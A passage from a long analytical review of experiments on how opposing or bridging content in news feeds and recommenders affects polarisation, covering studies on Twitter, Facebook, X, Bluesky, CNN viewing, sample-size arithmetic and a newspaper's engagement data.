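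CNN viewers learned about the subjects the channel covered, and their attitudes on those subjects became more moderate. PolitiFact reports that they believed less misinformation about Joe Biden. They also became more likely to agree that Fox would not report it if Trump did something bad. In Picot's interview, *Priority Theme Spotlight*, Broockman and Kalla attribute this to what they call partisan coverage filtering, in which a channel selects facts that help its side, so people who watch only that channel may not know what it leaves out.

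Viewers' broader loyalties seem to have been harder to change. According to The Mary Sue, a popular culture site, nobody who watched CNN changed party, and the group's opinion of Biden and the Democrats did not improve.

With groups of 304 and 459 people, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.21 SD without adjusting for earlier answers, so it could have missed a change in feelings as small as the one Levy found. The quizzes may also have made people pay closer attention to CNN's facts than they would have otherwise. And because nearly all the participants were Republicans, the experiment does not show how loyal CNN viewers would respond to a month of Fox.

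### Why the Twitter and Facebook results differ

The main outcome Bail and colleagues measured was ideological polarisation, while Levy found a reduction in affective polarisation, so both findings could be true of the same person. People often cite the first study as evidence that opposing views polarise and the second as evidence that they do the opposite, but the results conflict less than this suggests.

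Policy views are the only outcome the two experiments share. Bail and colleagues found a shift among Republicans, while Levy found no overall effect. The content may explain the difference. *A systematic review of worldwide causal and correlational evidence on digital media* notes that Levy used news outlets where the Twitter experiment used opinion leaders. In a tweet, a senator usually tells readers which side to be on. Newspapers more often post about events, which readers can learn about without accepting the paper's politics. The contrast is not complete, since the Twitter bots also reposted media organisations and some outlets in Levy's experiment are fiercely partisan.

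The bot also sent 24 messages a day, or about 720 in a month, while Levy's participants saw roughly two extra posts a day from the opposing outlets, at least on their computers. If irritation builds with repetition, the bot had many more chances to cause it.

Payment also brought in different people. Those who followed the bot did not know what they had agreed to read, and the money gave them a reason to keep reading even if the content annoyed them. Levy's participants could see the outlets' names, and about half declined to subscribe. Those who subscribed to opposing outlets were slightly more open to new ideas than those who declined. Effects among people who subscribe freely may therefore be poor evidence of how opposing news affects readers who would rather avoid it. Earlier research on cable news, reviewed by Liu and colleagues, also found that partisan programmes affect people who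 prefer entertainment differently from people who would choose like-minded news.

Payment alone is a poor explanation for backfire, however, because Broockman and Kalla also paid their participants. Both their experiment and the Twitter one gave Republicans liberal-leaning content for about a month and tested them on it, but participants' policy views moved away from the content in the Twitter experiment and towards it in Broockman and Kalla's. The form of the content is therefore a more plausible cause than payment, party or duration. An hour of CNN can present facts that a Fox viewer has not heard, which a short post from a politician rarely does.

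Watching CNN may also have reduced the time people spent on Fox, whereas the bot's messages were added to the feed. If so, some of the moderation could have come from watching less like-minded news. The same applies to Levy's main comparison, which is between people offered opposing outlets and people offered like-minded ones. If seeing less like-minded news does moderate people, a news site would have reason to replace some of Dana's liberal articles with conservative ones rather than add conservative ones at the bottom of her usual page.

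The difference could be due to chance, because the lower end of the range for Republicans on Twitter is 0.03 points, close to zero. To find out, researchers could randomly assign Republicans and Democrats to opposing politicians' posts or opposing news articles, pay half of each group to read them, and ask everyone about both policies and parties.

### How well the backfire claim holds up

The table sets out which kinds of opposing content researchers have tried and what happened.

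| Experiment | Opposing content | Amount | Policy views | Feelings about the other side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess and Coppock | Research summaries, graphs and advocacy videos | One survey session | Moved towards the content or did not clearly change | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | YouTube videos in a balanced mix | 23 minutes on average | Mostly no detectable change | No consistent change |
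| Bail and colleagues | Tweets from politicians, commentators, media and campaign groups | 24 a day for a month | Republicans moved away, Democrats showed no clear change | Not in the main results |
| Levy | Facebook posts from well-known outlets | About 31 extra posts in two weeks | No detectable change | Slightly less hostile |
| Casas and colleagues | Articles from highly partisan sites | Six articles in twelve days | No detectable change | No clear change |
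| Broockman and Kalla | CNN programmes | About 25 hours in a month | More moderate on subjects CNN covered | Apparently no warmer |

Only the Republicans on Twitter show clear backfire. Bail and colleagues ran a careful experiment and had predicted the asymmetry, so their result deserves some weight. But no other experiment in the table supports a general rule that opposing content backfires.

Some evidence for backfire comes from other research. In an experiment by the political scientist Matthew Levendusky, liberals watched clips from Fox and conservatives watched clips from MSNBC, and those who already had strong views became more extreme. Guess and Coppock also review experiments on factual corrections. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler found in 2010 that correcting a false claim about weapons of mass destruction in Iraq could strengthen belief in it. When Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter ran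 36 versions of that experiment on various issues, they found backfire in only one. In two other studies, however, corrections about vaccines made people who distrusted vaccines less willing to have them. A recommender that pairs articles on disputed facts could therefore cause backfire, even if articles about policy rarely do.

The experiments also provide a rough check on the opinion models with repulsion. In the worked example earlier, a single article at −2 pushed a reader at +1 to the right by 0.6 points. Republicans on Twitter shifted by only 0.08 points, converted to the same four-point range, after a month of messages. The articles from Breitbart and Mother Jones were about as distant as American news gets, but produced no detectable repulsion. Axelrod and colleagues took the idea of repulsion from the Twitter result, but made it stronger than that result supports.

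Discounting is harder to rule out than backfire. Most people who received opposing content moved slightly towards it or did not move, as they would if they gave it less weight than like-minded content. In the death penalty experiment, the same two reports changed supporters' attitudes by 0.65 points when they opposed capital punishment, but changed opponents' attitudes by only 0.15 when they favoured it. Both groups changed their beliefs about deterrence by similar amounts, so opponents may have accepted the evidence but still objected to executions on moral grounds. Similarly, articles can correct Dana's beliefs about a gun law's effects without changing whether she wants the law.

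How Dana feels about the source is a separate matter. Peterson and Kagalwala (2021), in *When Unfamiliarity Breeds Contempt*, found that people are often hostile to outlets they associate with the other party but seldom read. In three survey experiments, seeing neutral or non-political stories from these outlets reduced that hostility. A system that labels stories by outlet would count them as opposing. A Fox News report on a hurricane might improve Dana's opinion of Fox, but it would not tell her why conservatives oppose stricter gun laws.

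## Experiments that change what live feeds show

A news site that recommended opposing articles would change what appears on the page and leave readers free to scroll past, without paying them to read or quizzing them afterwards. Several teams have run experiments of this kind on social media feeds, mostly around American elections. Unlike a newspaper, a feed mixes political posts with family photos, jokes and advertisements, so a large change in ranking can make only a small difference to the politics people see.

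### Moving like-minded posts down

For *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) worked with Facebook's owner, Meta, under an agreement that Meta could not block the results. They first measured what American adults saw on Facebook in the summer of 2020. The median user got 50.4% of posts from like-minded friends, groups and Pages (the public profiles of organisations and celebrities) and 14.7% from opposing ones. Political posts made up about 7% of what the median user saw.

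From late September to late December 2020, the team moved posts from like-minded sources down the feeds of about half of 23,377 volunteers. The program classified each post by its source, regardless of subject. If Dana had taken part, her liberal cousin's holiday photos would have moved down, and a recipe from a conservative colleague would have counted as opposing.

| Source of posts | Share of usual feed | Share of changed feed | Approximate change in posts seen per day |
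|---|---|---|---|
| Like-minded | 53.7% | 36.2% | −51 |
| Opposing | 20.7% | 27.9% | +16 |
| Neither | 25.6% | 35.9% | +23 |
| All | 100% | 100% | −12 |

Most of the replacement posts came from sources with no clear lean. If about 7% of the 16 extra posts from opposing sources were political, participants saw roughly one more opposing political post a day. The change also reduced the share of uncivil posts from 3.15% to 2.81%.

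None of the eight attitude measures changed detectably. They included affective polarisation, how extreme people's politics were, and belief in false claims that suited their party. Seven of the eight estimates were within 0.03 SD of zero, and Nyhan and colleagues could rule out effects of 0.12 SD or more on any of the eight measures. They calculate that the sample was large enough to detect an effect of 0.019 SD on affective polarisation. They then weighted the answers to represent Facebook users in general, which usually makes estimates less precise, but any effect was still probably very small.

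Participants' behaviour partly counteracted the change. They were more likely than the control group to like, share or comment on each like-minded post they still saw, and less likely to engage with each opposing post. Time on Facebook did not change significantly.

This is good evidence that showing people fewer like-minded posts for three months has little effect on their politics, but much weaker evidence about the effects of opposing news, because so little of the content that replaced those posts was both political and opposed to participants' views.

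### When switching something off is not the reverse of switching it on

Removing content may also have little effect because earlier exposure has already influenced people. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested this on X, formerly Twitter, in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to spend about seven weeks on either X's algorithmic feed or its chronological one, which shows the newest posts from accounts a person follows. Some users had to switch feeds, and others kept the one they already used.

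Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those told to switch to the algorithm ended up 0.12 SD more conservative on a measure combining their policy priorities with their views on the war in Ukraine and the criminal investigations into Donald Trump. Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on people who were used to it. Affective polarisation did not change in either group.

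A likely reason is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. The algorithmic feed showed more posts from political activists than the chronological feed, and far fewer from news outlets (11% versus 27% of posts). People who switched to it began following more conservative activists, whose posts would keep appearing in a chronological feed. But users had originally chosen their own setting, so the two groups may also have differed in ways the researchers did not measure.

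For a newspaper, an experiment on ranking alone could therefore miss a lasting effect. If an opposing recommendation led Dana to subscribe to a conservative columnist's newsletter, she would keep receiving it after the site went back to its old recommender.

The X experiment also offers weak evidence about backfire. The algorithm raised the conservative share of the political posts that Democrats saw from 5.4% to 9.3%, and their views hardly changed. The change in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents. However, the sample was too small to compare the parties reliably, and Democrats still saw very few opposing posts.

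### Five new algorithms

Stray and colleagues made more varied changes in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, whose results came out in March 2026. They held a competition for ranking algorithms that might improve relations between political groups, chose three entries, and added two algorithms of their own. Participants installed a Chrome extension that worked on Facebook, X and Reddit. Each time someone opened a feed, the extension sent the first posts (usually up to 50) to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts passed through the same server unchanged, so that both groups had the same delay.

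The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025 with 9,386 people, of whom 62% were Democrats or leaned that way. Two of the algorithms change only the order of posts and comments:

- **Uprank Bridging** scores each item for reasoning, personal stories, compassion, curiosity, respect and signs of shared interests, then moves the items with the highest averages up.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** also subtracts points for insults, threats, stereotyping, moral outrage and similar qualities.

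Neither of them considers which side a post supports. The three that won the competition choose new content and are closer to news recommendation.

Diverse Approval replaces political posts with ones that both sides should value. A language model estimates, on a scale from 1 to 5, how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican and an average Democrat would find each post. A post is eligible only if both ratings are at least 3, and its score is the lower of the two. For example, a post rated 4 and 3 gets a score of 3, while a post rated 5 and 2 is excluded. The team did not systematically check these estimates against real people's opinions.

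Challenging Stereotypes replaces the most political fifth of the feed, mostly with posts that contradict what people expect of each party, such as a report that Texas produces more solar energy than California. The program also uses participants' answers on nine issues to find posts they would partly disagree with from sources they usually agree with, or the reverse. For Dana, that could be a liberal magazine criticising a gun law. The program alternates between inserting liberal and conservative posts, and discards strongly partisan ones.

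Add News adds posts from a pool of reliable news outlets, up to 15% of what a person sees in a day, and removes nothing. When it draws from the pool, it gives left-leaning outlets a quarter of the weight, moderate ones half and right-leaning ones a quarter. If those proportions held in Dana's feed, at most about four posts in every 100 would be additions from the right.

To personalise the news, the program takes 50 posts from a participant's recent feeds and, for each one, finds the five news posts with the most similar embeddings. It then adds the news posts that come up most often. Stray and colleagues did not try to keep the political balance at this stage, so partisan vocabulary could favour outlets on a participant's own side, as in the worked example at the start.

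None of the five is a furthest-neighbour rule. Add News offers a balanced mix, and Diverse Approval is a form of bridging. Challenging Stereotypes comes closest to choosing opposing content, but it selects for partial disagreement and screens out the kind of article a distance-based rule would favour.

### A small fall in affective polarisation

Stray and colleagues combined the feeling thermometer with the question about having friends from each party. They surveyed people when they joined, just before the November election and again in January. The table compares each algorithm with the control group, and negative numbers mean less polarisation or a worse experience. The 95% ranges come from the published standard errors.

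| Algorithm | Affective polarisation, SD (95% range) | Reported experience, SD | Facebook, minutes per day | X, minutes per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 (−0.052 to +0.022) | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 (−0.075 to −0.009) | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 (−0.057 to +0.017) | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 |
| Add News | −0.044 (−0.077 to −0.011) | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 |
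| Diverse Approval | −0.011 (−0.046 to +0.024) | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 |
| All five, as published | −0.027 (−0.051 to −0.003) | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 |

The combined effect of 0.027 SD is close to the 0.03 SD that Levy found when he offered people subscriptions to opposing outlets. The thermometer gap between the parties fell by about 1.5 degrees from an average of roughly 40. That equals two and a half years of the gap's long-term rise in the United States, but this estimate is less certain than the one for the combined measure, with a 95% range from a fall of 3.0 degrees to a rise of 0.1.

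About half of the combined effect came from people feeling cooler towards their own party, and the other half from feeling warmer towards the opposing one. Neither change was statistically significant on its own. A smaller gap is therefore not quite the same as liking opponents more. Empathy for the other side and support for political violence did not detectably change, although people became slightly more trusting of others in general.

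"Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" were the only algorithms with statistically significant effects on polarisation, but this does not show that they work better than the others. If all five had a true effect of 0.027 SD, each would have had about a one-in-three chance of reaching significance, so we would expect one or two of them to do so. Stray and colleagues also say that they could not distinguish the algorithms' effects from one another.

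The Add News result is still the most relevant one for newspapers, since the intervention gives people more news from across the spectrum. The extra news did not measurably improve their scores on a quiz about recent headlines, so they may have noticed the posts without learning much from them. The experiment also did not separate the effect of more news from the effect of balanced news. A version that added only like-minded or only moderate outlets would show whether the opposing articles mattered.

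Add News builds partly on an experiment by Muhammed Haroon, Magdalena Wojcieszak and colleagues, *Nudging the recommendation algorithm increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube* (2023). They played videos from politically balanced news channels in the background on participants' accounts so that YouTube's recommender would learn to suggest more news. YouTube then recommended more news and participants watched more of it, but affective polarisation did not detectably change. A site that cannot replace its recommender could use the same method to broaden what people see, though this result gives less reason than Add News to expect warmer feelings towards political opponents.

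### Worse experiences and uneven engagement

The measure of experience was based on whether people reported that, in the past two weeks, they had learned something useful, had a meaningful connection with someone, been negatively affected by something, or seen content they considered bad for the world. Scores fell by 0.068 SD with Add News and 0.064 SD with Challenging Stereotypes. Only these two of the five algorithms had statistically significant effects.

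Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and surprising opinions may be unpleasant, or that the programs removed posts people valued. Removal is a poor explanation for Add News, which removed nothing. Diverse Approval also replaced political posts with posts from accounts that people did not necessarily follow, yet its users' reported experience hardly changed. The content the other two programs added seems a more likely cause. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's article announcing the results, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, adds that the team had little chance to test the algorithms on users and improve them beforehand.

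Both the loss and the gain are small. With Add News, experience worsened by slightly more standard deviations than polarisation improved. These are different measures, so a publisher cannot subtract one from the other. It would have to decide how much annoyance to accept for a slightly less hostile readership, and readers who leave would get no benefit from the articles.

People whose feeds used the Challenging Stereotypes algorithm spent about 12% more time on X, and their likes, shares and other actions there rose by 39%, even though they reported a worse experience overall. Judged only by activity, the algorithm would have looked successful on X. The same people spent about 8% less time on Facebook.

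Diverse Approval had nearly the opposite effect. Time on X fell by about 17% and actions there by 24%, with no significant change in time on Facebook. Posts that both sides can accept may give people less to argue about, although the experiment did not test this explanation. The result shows that bridging content can reduce engagement. It could also mean that people spent less time in pointless arguments, which readers might welcome more than publishers would.

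The published combined estimate for time spent on X is a rise of 0.32 minutes a day, but the five separate estimates average only 0.13. The combined figures for time on Facebook, X and Reddit all match those for the two bridging-score algorithms alone almost exactly. The statistical model compares people who started on the same date, and these two algorithms started a month before the others, so the combined figures probably contain little or no information about the other three. Readers can judge those three only from their own rows in the table. The combined estimate for polarisation comes from a different model and does match the average of the five.

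### Changing the hostility instead of the lean

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed the amount of hostility in people's X feeds without trying to change the political balance (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, 2024; later version published in *Science*, 2025). They used a language model to check political posts for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post with at least four of the eight counted as hostile. Before the intervention, about one in ten posts in participants' feeds was hostile by this measure.

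The team ran two experiments in the summer of 2024, which 1,256 people completed in total. One moved hostile posts far down the feed, and the other added hostile posts that matched the participant's political leaning. After a week, the researchers asked participants to rate supporters of the opposing party on the feeling thermometer.

| Change to the feed | People | Exposure to hostile posts, compared with control | Warmth towards the other party (95% range) |
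|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | 727 | −91% | +2.1 degrees (+0.2 to +4.1) |
| Hostile posts added | 529 | +23% | −2.5 degrees (−4.8 to −0.2) |

The two effects are nearly equal in size, although the changes in exposure were very different. Adding a little hostility may harm as much as removing most of it helps, but the ranges are so wide that the true effects could easily differ.

People who saw fewer hostile posts also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, though these differences had disappeared by the final survey. Neither experiment detected a change in time on the site or in how often people liked or reposted what they saw. Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5 degrees with Piccardi and colleagues' result, but Stray's team measured the gap between ratings of the two parties, whereas Piccardi's team asked only about the opposing party.

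Most of the inserted posts were attacks on the other party by people on the participant's own side, like those Dana might see from an angry liberal, so the harm came from these attacks. The experiments do not show how she would react to a conservative attacking liberals. They do give a site a good reason to check both opposing and like-minded articles for hostility as well as lean. Removing a liberal tirade from her page might make her warmer towards conservatives even if she sees no conservative arguments.

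Researchers have also tried reducing the influence of the loudest users. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) built three feeds for Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders design feeds. For eight weeks around the 2024 election, 2,000 Democrats and Republicans used a feed that favoured engaging posts, a chronological feed, or one that gave less prominence to extreme users. This last feed did not select for a range of political views (Kellogg Insight, *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?*, 2026), but it did make toxic posts less likely to appear and constructive ones more likely (Northwestern University, *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, 2026).

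After the election, the engagement feed contained nearly 80% more moral outrage than the chronological feed. People using the engagement feed also came to think that the two parties disliked each other more. The feed that limited extreme users contained less outrage and toxicity than the engagement feed, and after the election people said they enjoyed Bluesky more with it. But Brady and colleagues found that this feed did not significantly change how much animosity people perceived.

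Perceived animosity is people's estimate of how the parties feel about each other, and it can change without any change in people's own feelings. The researchers measured participants' own dislike of the other party only as an exploratory outcome. Bluesky's users lean left, so the experiment is a poor guide to how conservatives would respond. It does suggest that a feed can have less political anger without being duller, which would be useful to a site that wanted to add calm opposing articles.

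### Small effects that last as long as the feed does

Other ways of reducing partisan dislike have produced larger effects. *Why depolarization is hard* (2025), by Derek Holliday, Yphtach Lelkes and Sean Westwood, combined the results of many earlier attempts. Stray and colleagues report that the average improvement was 5.4 degrees on the feeling thermometer, more than three times what their own algorithms achieved. Holliday and colleagues doubted that such techniques could have lasting effects or reach many people. Most were one-off sessions whose effects wear off, and the Prosocial Ranking Challenge article gives the examples of watching an advertisement, talking to someone and taking a quiz.

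A change to a feed can reach every user and run for years, so a much smaller effect could matter more. The experiment by Stray and colleagues suggests that the effect lasts for some months while the altered feed stays on. It does not show whether people would keep their warmer feelings if the old feed came back, because they took the final survey while the extension was still running, after about three to four months. The announcement describes the effects of an algorithmic change as permanent and "potentially compounding", which goes beyond what the experiment measured.

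The effect may well be larger if a platform adopted one of these algorithms. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where participants spent an average of about eight and a half minutes a day on the three sites combined, so it could not change what they saw on their phones. Stray and colleagues also expect that less polarised users would share less divisive posts, and that journalists and politicians would write differently if a calmer style reached more readers.

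Those indirect effects could also work in the opposite direction. Writers who learned which words a bridging classifier scores highly could attack opponents in a caring tone. A newspaper would also benefit less from network effects than a social platform, because its readers do not write most of what appears on the page.

### How many readers a test would need

Effects this small are difficult to detect, and the arithmetic shows which studies could have found them. Suppose an experiment has two groups of n people and measures affective polarisation in standard deviations. Even if both groups got the same feed, chance would make their averages differ. The standard error, which is the typical size of this chance difference, is √(2/n). For an 80% chance of detecting a real effect d at the usual 5% significance level, d has to be 2.8 times the standard error. That number is the sum of 1.96, for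 the significance level, and 0.84, for the 80% chance. Rearranging gives

n = 2 × 2.8² / d²

Detecting an effect of 0.03 standard deviations requires about 17,400 people in each group. An effect half as large would require four times as many.

A survey before the experiment reduces the number a great deal. People who disliked the other party in September usually still dislike it in December, so researchers can predict much of each person's final answer from the first one and compare what is left. If the correlation between the two answers is r, then

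n = 2 × 2.8² × (1 − r²) / d²

With r at 0.8, the last factor is 0.36 and n falls to about 6,300. A correlation this high is realistic, judging by the study by Nyhan and colleagues. With about 11,700 people in each group, the smallest effect they could detect without adjusting for earlier answers would be 0.037 SD. They reported 0.019 SD, which implies that the earlier answers predicted the later ones about as well as a correlation of 0.85 would.

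| People in each group | Smallest effect with an 80% chance of detection | Same, with a baseline survey (r = 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | 0.55 SD | 0.33 SD |
| 500 | 0.18 SD | 0.11 SD |
| 6,300 | 0.05 SD | 0.03 SD |
| 17,400 | 0.03 SD | 0.02 SD |

Liu and colleagues' study of news sliders had 51 people in each group. That is a normal size for a study of clicks and satisfaction, but without a baseline survey, a polarisation study that small could reliably detect only an effect of about 0.55 SD or more. In the sample used by Stray and colleagues, that is about 19 degrees, nearly half the average gap between the parties. If such a study found no effect on polarisation, we would learn almost nothing about effects as small as those in the large experiments. If it did find one, the estimate would almost certainly be too high, because an effect that small could reach significance only if the study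 overestimated it.

Even the Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a little too small to reliably detect an effect of the size it found. With a standard error of 0.012 SD, it had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.034 SD, somewhat larger than the 0.027 SD it reported. The results for single algorithms are more likely to be exaggerated. For each algorithm, an effect had to be about 0.05 SD to have an 80% chance of being detected, so the 0.044 SD reported for Add News may well be smaller in a replication.

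These numbers include only people who finish the experiment. Only 53% of participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge completed a survey after the new feeds began, so an experiment with similar losses would need almost 12,000 people in each group at the start. The team contacted over 250,000 people to find its 9,386 participants. At that rate, outside researchers testing one new feed against a control would have to contact about 640,000 people. A platform or a large publisher could recruit far more cheaply by inviting readers on its own pages, as Facebook did for Nyhan and colleagues.

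Testing whether furthest-neighbour recommendation produces better opposing articles than a simpler rule would be even harder. Both groups would get opposing news, so the difference between them should be smaller than the overall effect of opposing news. If that difference were 0.015 SD, each group would need about 25,000 people even with a baseline survey. A newspaper would do better to start with the smaller test of reader satisfaction outlined earlier, since the selection method could affect satisfaction much more than feelings about the other party.

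## What live platforms and publishers already show

Many people already see opposing content without a furthest-neighbour recommender. As noted earlier, about one in seven posts in the median American Facebook user's feed in 2020 came from an opposing source. Some users see far fewer. In *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown*, a Niskanen Center interview with the political scientist Andy Guess, the host describes research which found that some conservative Facebook users were in a media bubble they seem to have chosen.

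The amount of opposing content is a poor guide to its value. *Non-Polar Opposites* (2022) cites two studies of Reddit's politics forum, which found that supporters of opposing parties often talked to each other but that these exchanges tended to be more hostile.

### Posts that clash with users' values

X has a chronological feed, "Following", and an algorithmic one, "For You". Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues recorded both feeds in September and October 2024 for 715 American users who had installed a browser extension (*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, 2026). They then measured which posts from followed accounts were more likely to appear in For You.

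A language model labelled the posts for 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and protecting nature, and participants reported how much each value mattered to them. The researchers compared each participant's ranking of the values with a ranking of how much the algorithm boosted posts about them, using a correlation that is 1 if the order is the same and −1 if it is reversed. Suppose Dana ranks caring first, nature second and tradition third. If the algorithm boosts posts about tradition most and posts about caring least, her correlation is −1.

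Participants' values correlated on average at 0.30 with the values expressed by the accounts they followed, but at −0.15 with the values the algorithm boosted. The table compares the boosted posts with the posts participants reacted to.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the algorithm boosted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
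| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

In a replication, the correlation for boosted posts was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04).

Epstein and colleagues suggest a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values and the algorithm then shows them more such posts. X's published code from 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. But the evidence on replies is thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the study's 961 labelled reactions, which came from 149 people, were replies. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) says the study found that people are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, but the figures for likes and reposts show the opposite.

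The negative correlation could also arise if X's algorithm learned nothing from individual users. The team used Schwartz's list of values, and people in many countries tend to rank caring and dependability near the top of it. X's algorithm demoted posts that expressed these values. If it demoted them for everyone, most users would have a mismatch whether or not they ever replied to anything.

A post can also conflict with a reader's values without conflicting with their politics, or the reverse. Dana might share the values in a conservative's post about looking after a sick parent but not those in a liberal's boast about money. Researchers have to label the posts by their politics to learn how much opposing political content the algorithm promotes.

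### An audit by AI agents

Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, audited X with 1,120 accounts run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. Each account had one of 14 invented personas, with an age, a home city and a political type from a Pew survey. From 5 November 2024, the day of the presidential election, to 28 November, the accounts browsed X eight times a day, splitting their sessions equally between its two feeds. For every post, the model chose whether to like it, follow its author, read the replies or ignore it.

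Right-leaning posts made up 14.9% of the Following feed and about 18.4% of the For You feed, a relative increase of 23.3%. Left-leaning posts made up 6.5% of Following and about 6.1% of For You, a difference that could be due to chance. The next table separates the accounts by their politics, with 95% ranges in brackets.

| Change in share, For You compared with Following | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
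|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning posts | +22.3% (+11.5 to +34.2) | +24.5% (+16.2 to +37.2) |
| Left-leaning posts | −1.4% (−10.9 to +8.9) | −17.0% (−28.5 to −5.5) |
| Toxic posts | +80.3% (+50.4 to +109.7) | −4.0% (−16.7 to +12.0) |

X's algorithm showed left-leaning accounts more right-leaning posts, which is part of what a counter-attitudinal recommender would do. But it boosted those posts by about the same amount for right-leaning accounts, so this looks more like a general tilt than an attempt to show people opposing views. Left-leaning accounts also saw a much larger share of toxic posts in For You. The figures do not show how many of these came from the right, but the larger share is a reason to doubt that the extra opposing posts were good.

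The agents never wrote replies, so a habit of arguing with conservatives can't explain why the left-leaning accounts saw more right-leaning posts. X's algorithm may still have favoured posts that drew many replies from other people. For You also includes posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, so the comparison mixes the effect of ranking with the effect of a wider pool of posts.

All the accounts were new, and the researchers ran them just after Donald Trump's victory, when political posts were unusually prominent. They also instructed GPT-4o to like, follow or read replies at least once every five posts, and it may have predicted wrongly what a committed liberal would like. Real users in the experiment on X's feed described earlier also saw more conservative content with the algorithm on, so the tilt is less likely to have been just a product of the agents' behaviour.

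### Why Facebook held opposing news back

On Facebook in 2018, Levy found what looks like the opposite, with the algorithm showing subscribers fewer posts from opposing outlets than from like-minded ones. Differences in how often the outlets posted probably don't explain this, because most outlets were like-minded for some participants and opposing for others. The algorithm may have been responding to subscribers who scrolled past the opposing posts, in which case their own choices caused part of the shortfall.

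The two findings are compatible if a ranking depends on predicted reactions. For example, a site might score each post by adding Dana's chance of liking it to 27 times her chance of replying. Real rankings include many other terms, and the chances here are invented.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score from likes only | Score with replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal post in favour of a gun law | 10% | 0.5% | 0.10 | 0.24 |
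| Conservative post mocking the law's supporters | 1% | 2% | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Conservative newspaper's report on the law | 2% | 0.2% | 0.02 | 0.07 |

The liberal post ranks first if only likes count, but the conservative insult ranks far ahead once replies count too. The newspaper report ranks below the liberal post under both rules because Dana would neither like it much nor argue with it. One algorithm can therefore hold back news from the other side, as Facebook's did, and another can promote provocative posts from the other side, as X's may have done.

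The contrast between the platforms may be weaker than it appears. Facebook announced in January 2018 that it would favour posts that started conversations, so comments counted there too. Levy studied posts from news outlets, while the X studies covered posts of every kind. Nobody has tested the explanation by randomly changing the weight on replies and recording which opposing posts people then see.

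X has since changed its ranking. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) quotes Nikita Bier, the company's former head of product, as writing that the prediction of replies had been the largest cause of "ragebait", posts designed to make people angry. Bier wrote that X began giving predicted replies a 15-fold boost on friends' posts in July 2026, and that this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. The 2024 figures may no longer describe the site, but outside researchers would have to repeat the audits to check.

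### Why distance is not enough

A furthest-neighbour recommender could have the same problem as X. It selects articles that Dana's political opposites liked, and some of the articles conservatives like most are attacks on people like her. A conservative article on guns that explains an argument can have the same stance score and the same approval from her opposites as one that insults her, so the recommender could not use either measure to tell them apart.

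Comments would make things worse if the site counted them as a sign of interest. Each time Dana argued under a conservative article, the program would record that she valued it, which would distort its estimate of her politics as described earlier. A large number of comments could also look like proof that the feature was working.

What people say they want to see differs from what they do. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, a 2025 paper on Twitter, users slightly preferred the tweets chosen by the engagement-based algorithm to those in a chronological feed. But they were less likely to prefer the algorithm's choices of political tweets, which tended to be angrier and more hostile to the other side. Twitter's own tests had shown that the algorithm made people spend more time on the site.

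A site could therefore ask a sample of liberal readers whether they were glad to have seen a conservative article, and recommend it to Dana only if enough of them were. This is a version of the bridging test suggested earlier. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that instead ranks posts by readers' stated values. But Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers", in which people see only posts that match their existing values.

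### What a newspaper gains and loses

Newspapers also have to consider whether readers will pay. In *Engagement vs. Commitment*, Yan and Miller (2026) followed 119,913 registered users of a leading European newspaper for 40 weeks in the late 2010s. Its editors chose almost everything on the site, apart from one personalised box near the bottom of the homepage. A language model scored all 62,801 articles for emotional "us-versus-them" language and for their lean on economic, global and environmental questions. It rated 4.8% of the articles as highly emotional in this sense.

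People who choose heated articles may differ from those who don't, so Yan and Miller used week-to-week changes in how many heated articles the news desks published. If the economics desk published more than usual one week, people who habitually read about economics would come across more of them than sports fans would. In this comparison, one extra click on a heated article raised a reader's time on the site that week by about 12%. Readers opened more articles but did not visit on more days and were no more likely to subscribe.

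The second comparison used a national election. Around the vote, readers in the newspaper's home country clicked on more heated articles than readers in a neighbouring country with the same language. Each extra click apparently lowered the chance of subscribing that week by 1.6 percentage points, which is more than the usual chance of 0.63%. But the election added only about 0.15 such clicks per reader, which implies a fall of 0.24 points, still a very large effect for so little extra reading. Free election coverage elsewhere may also have reduced demand for subscriptions. Yan and Miller found no sign of such a decline before the election, but it could have begun with the vote.

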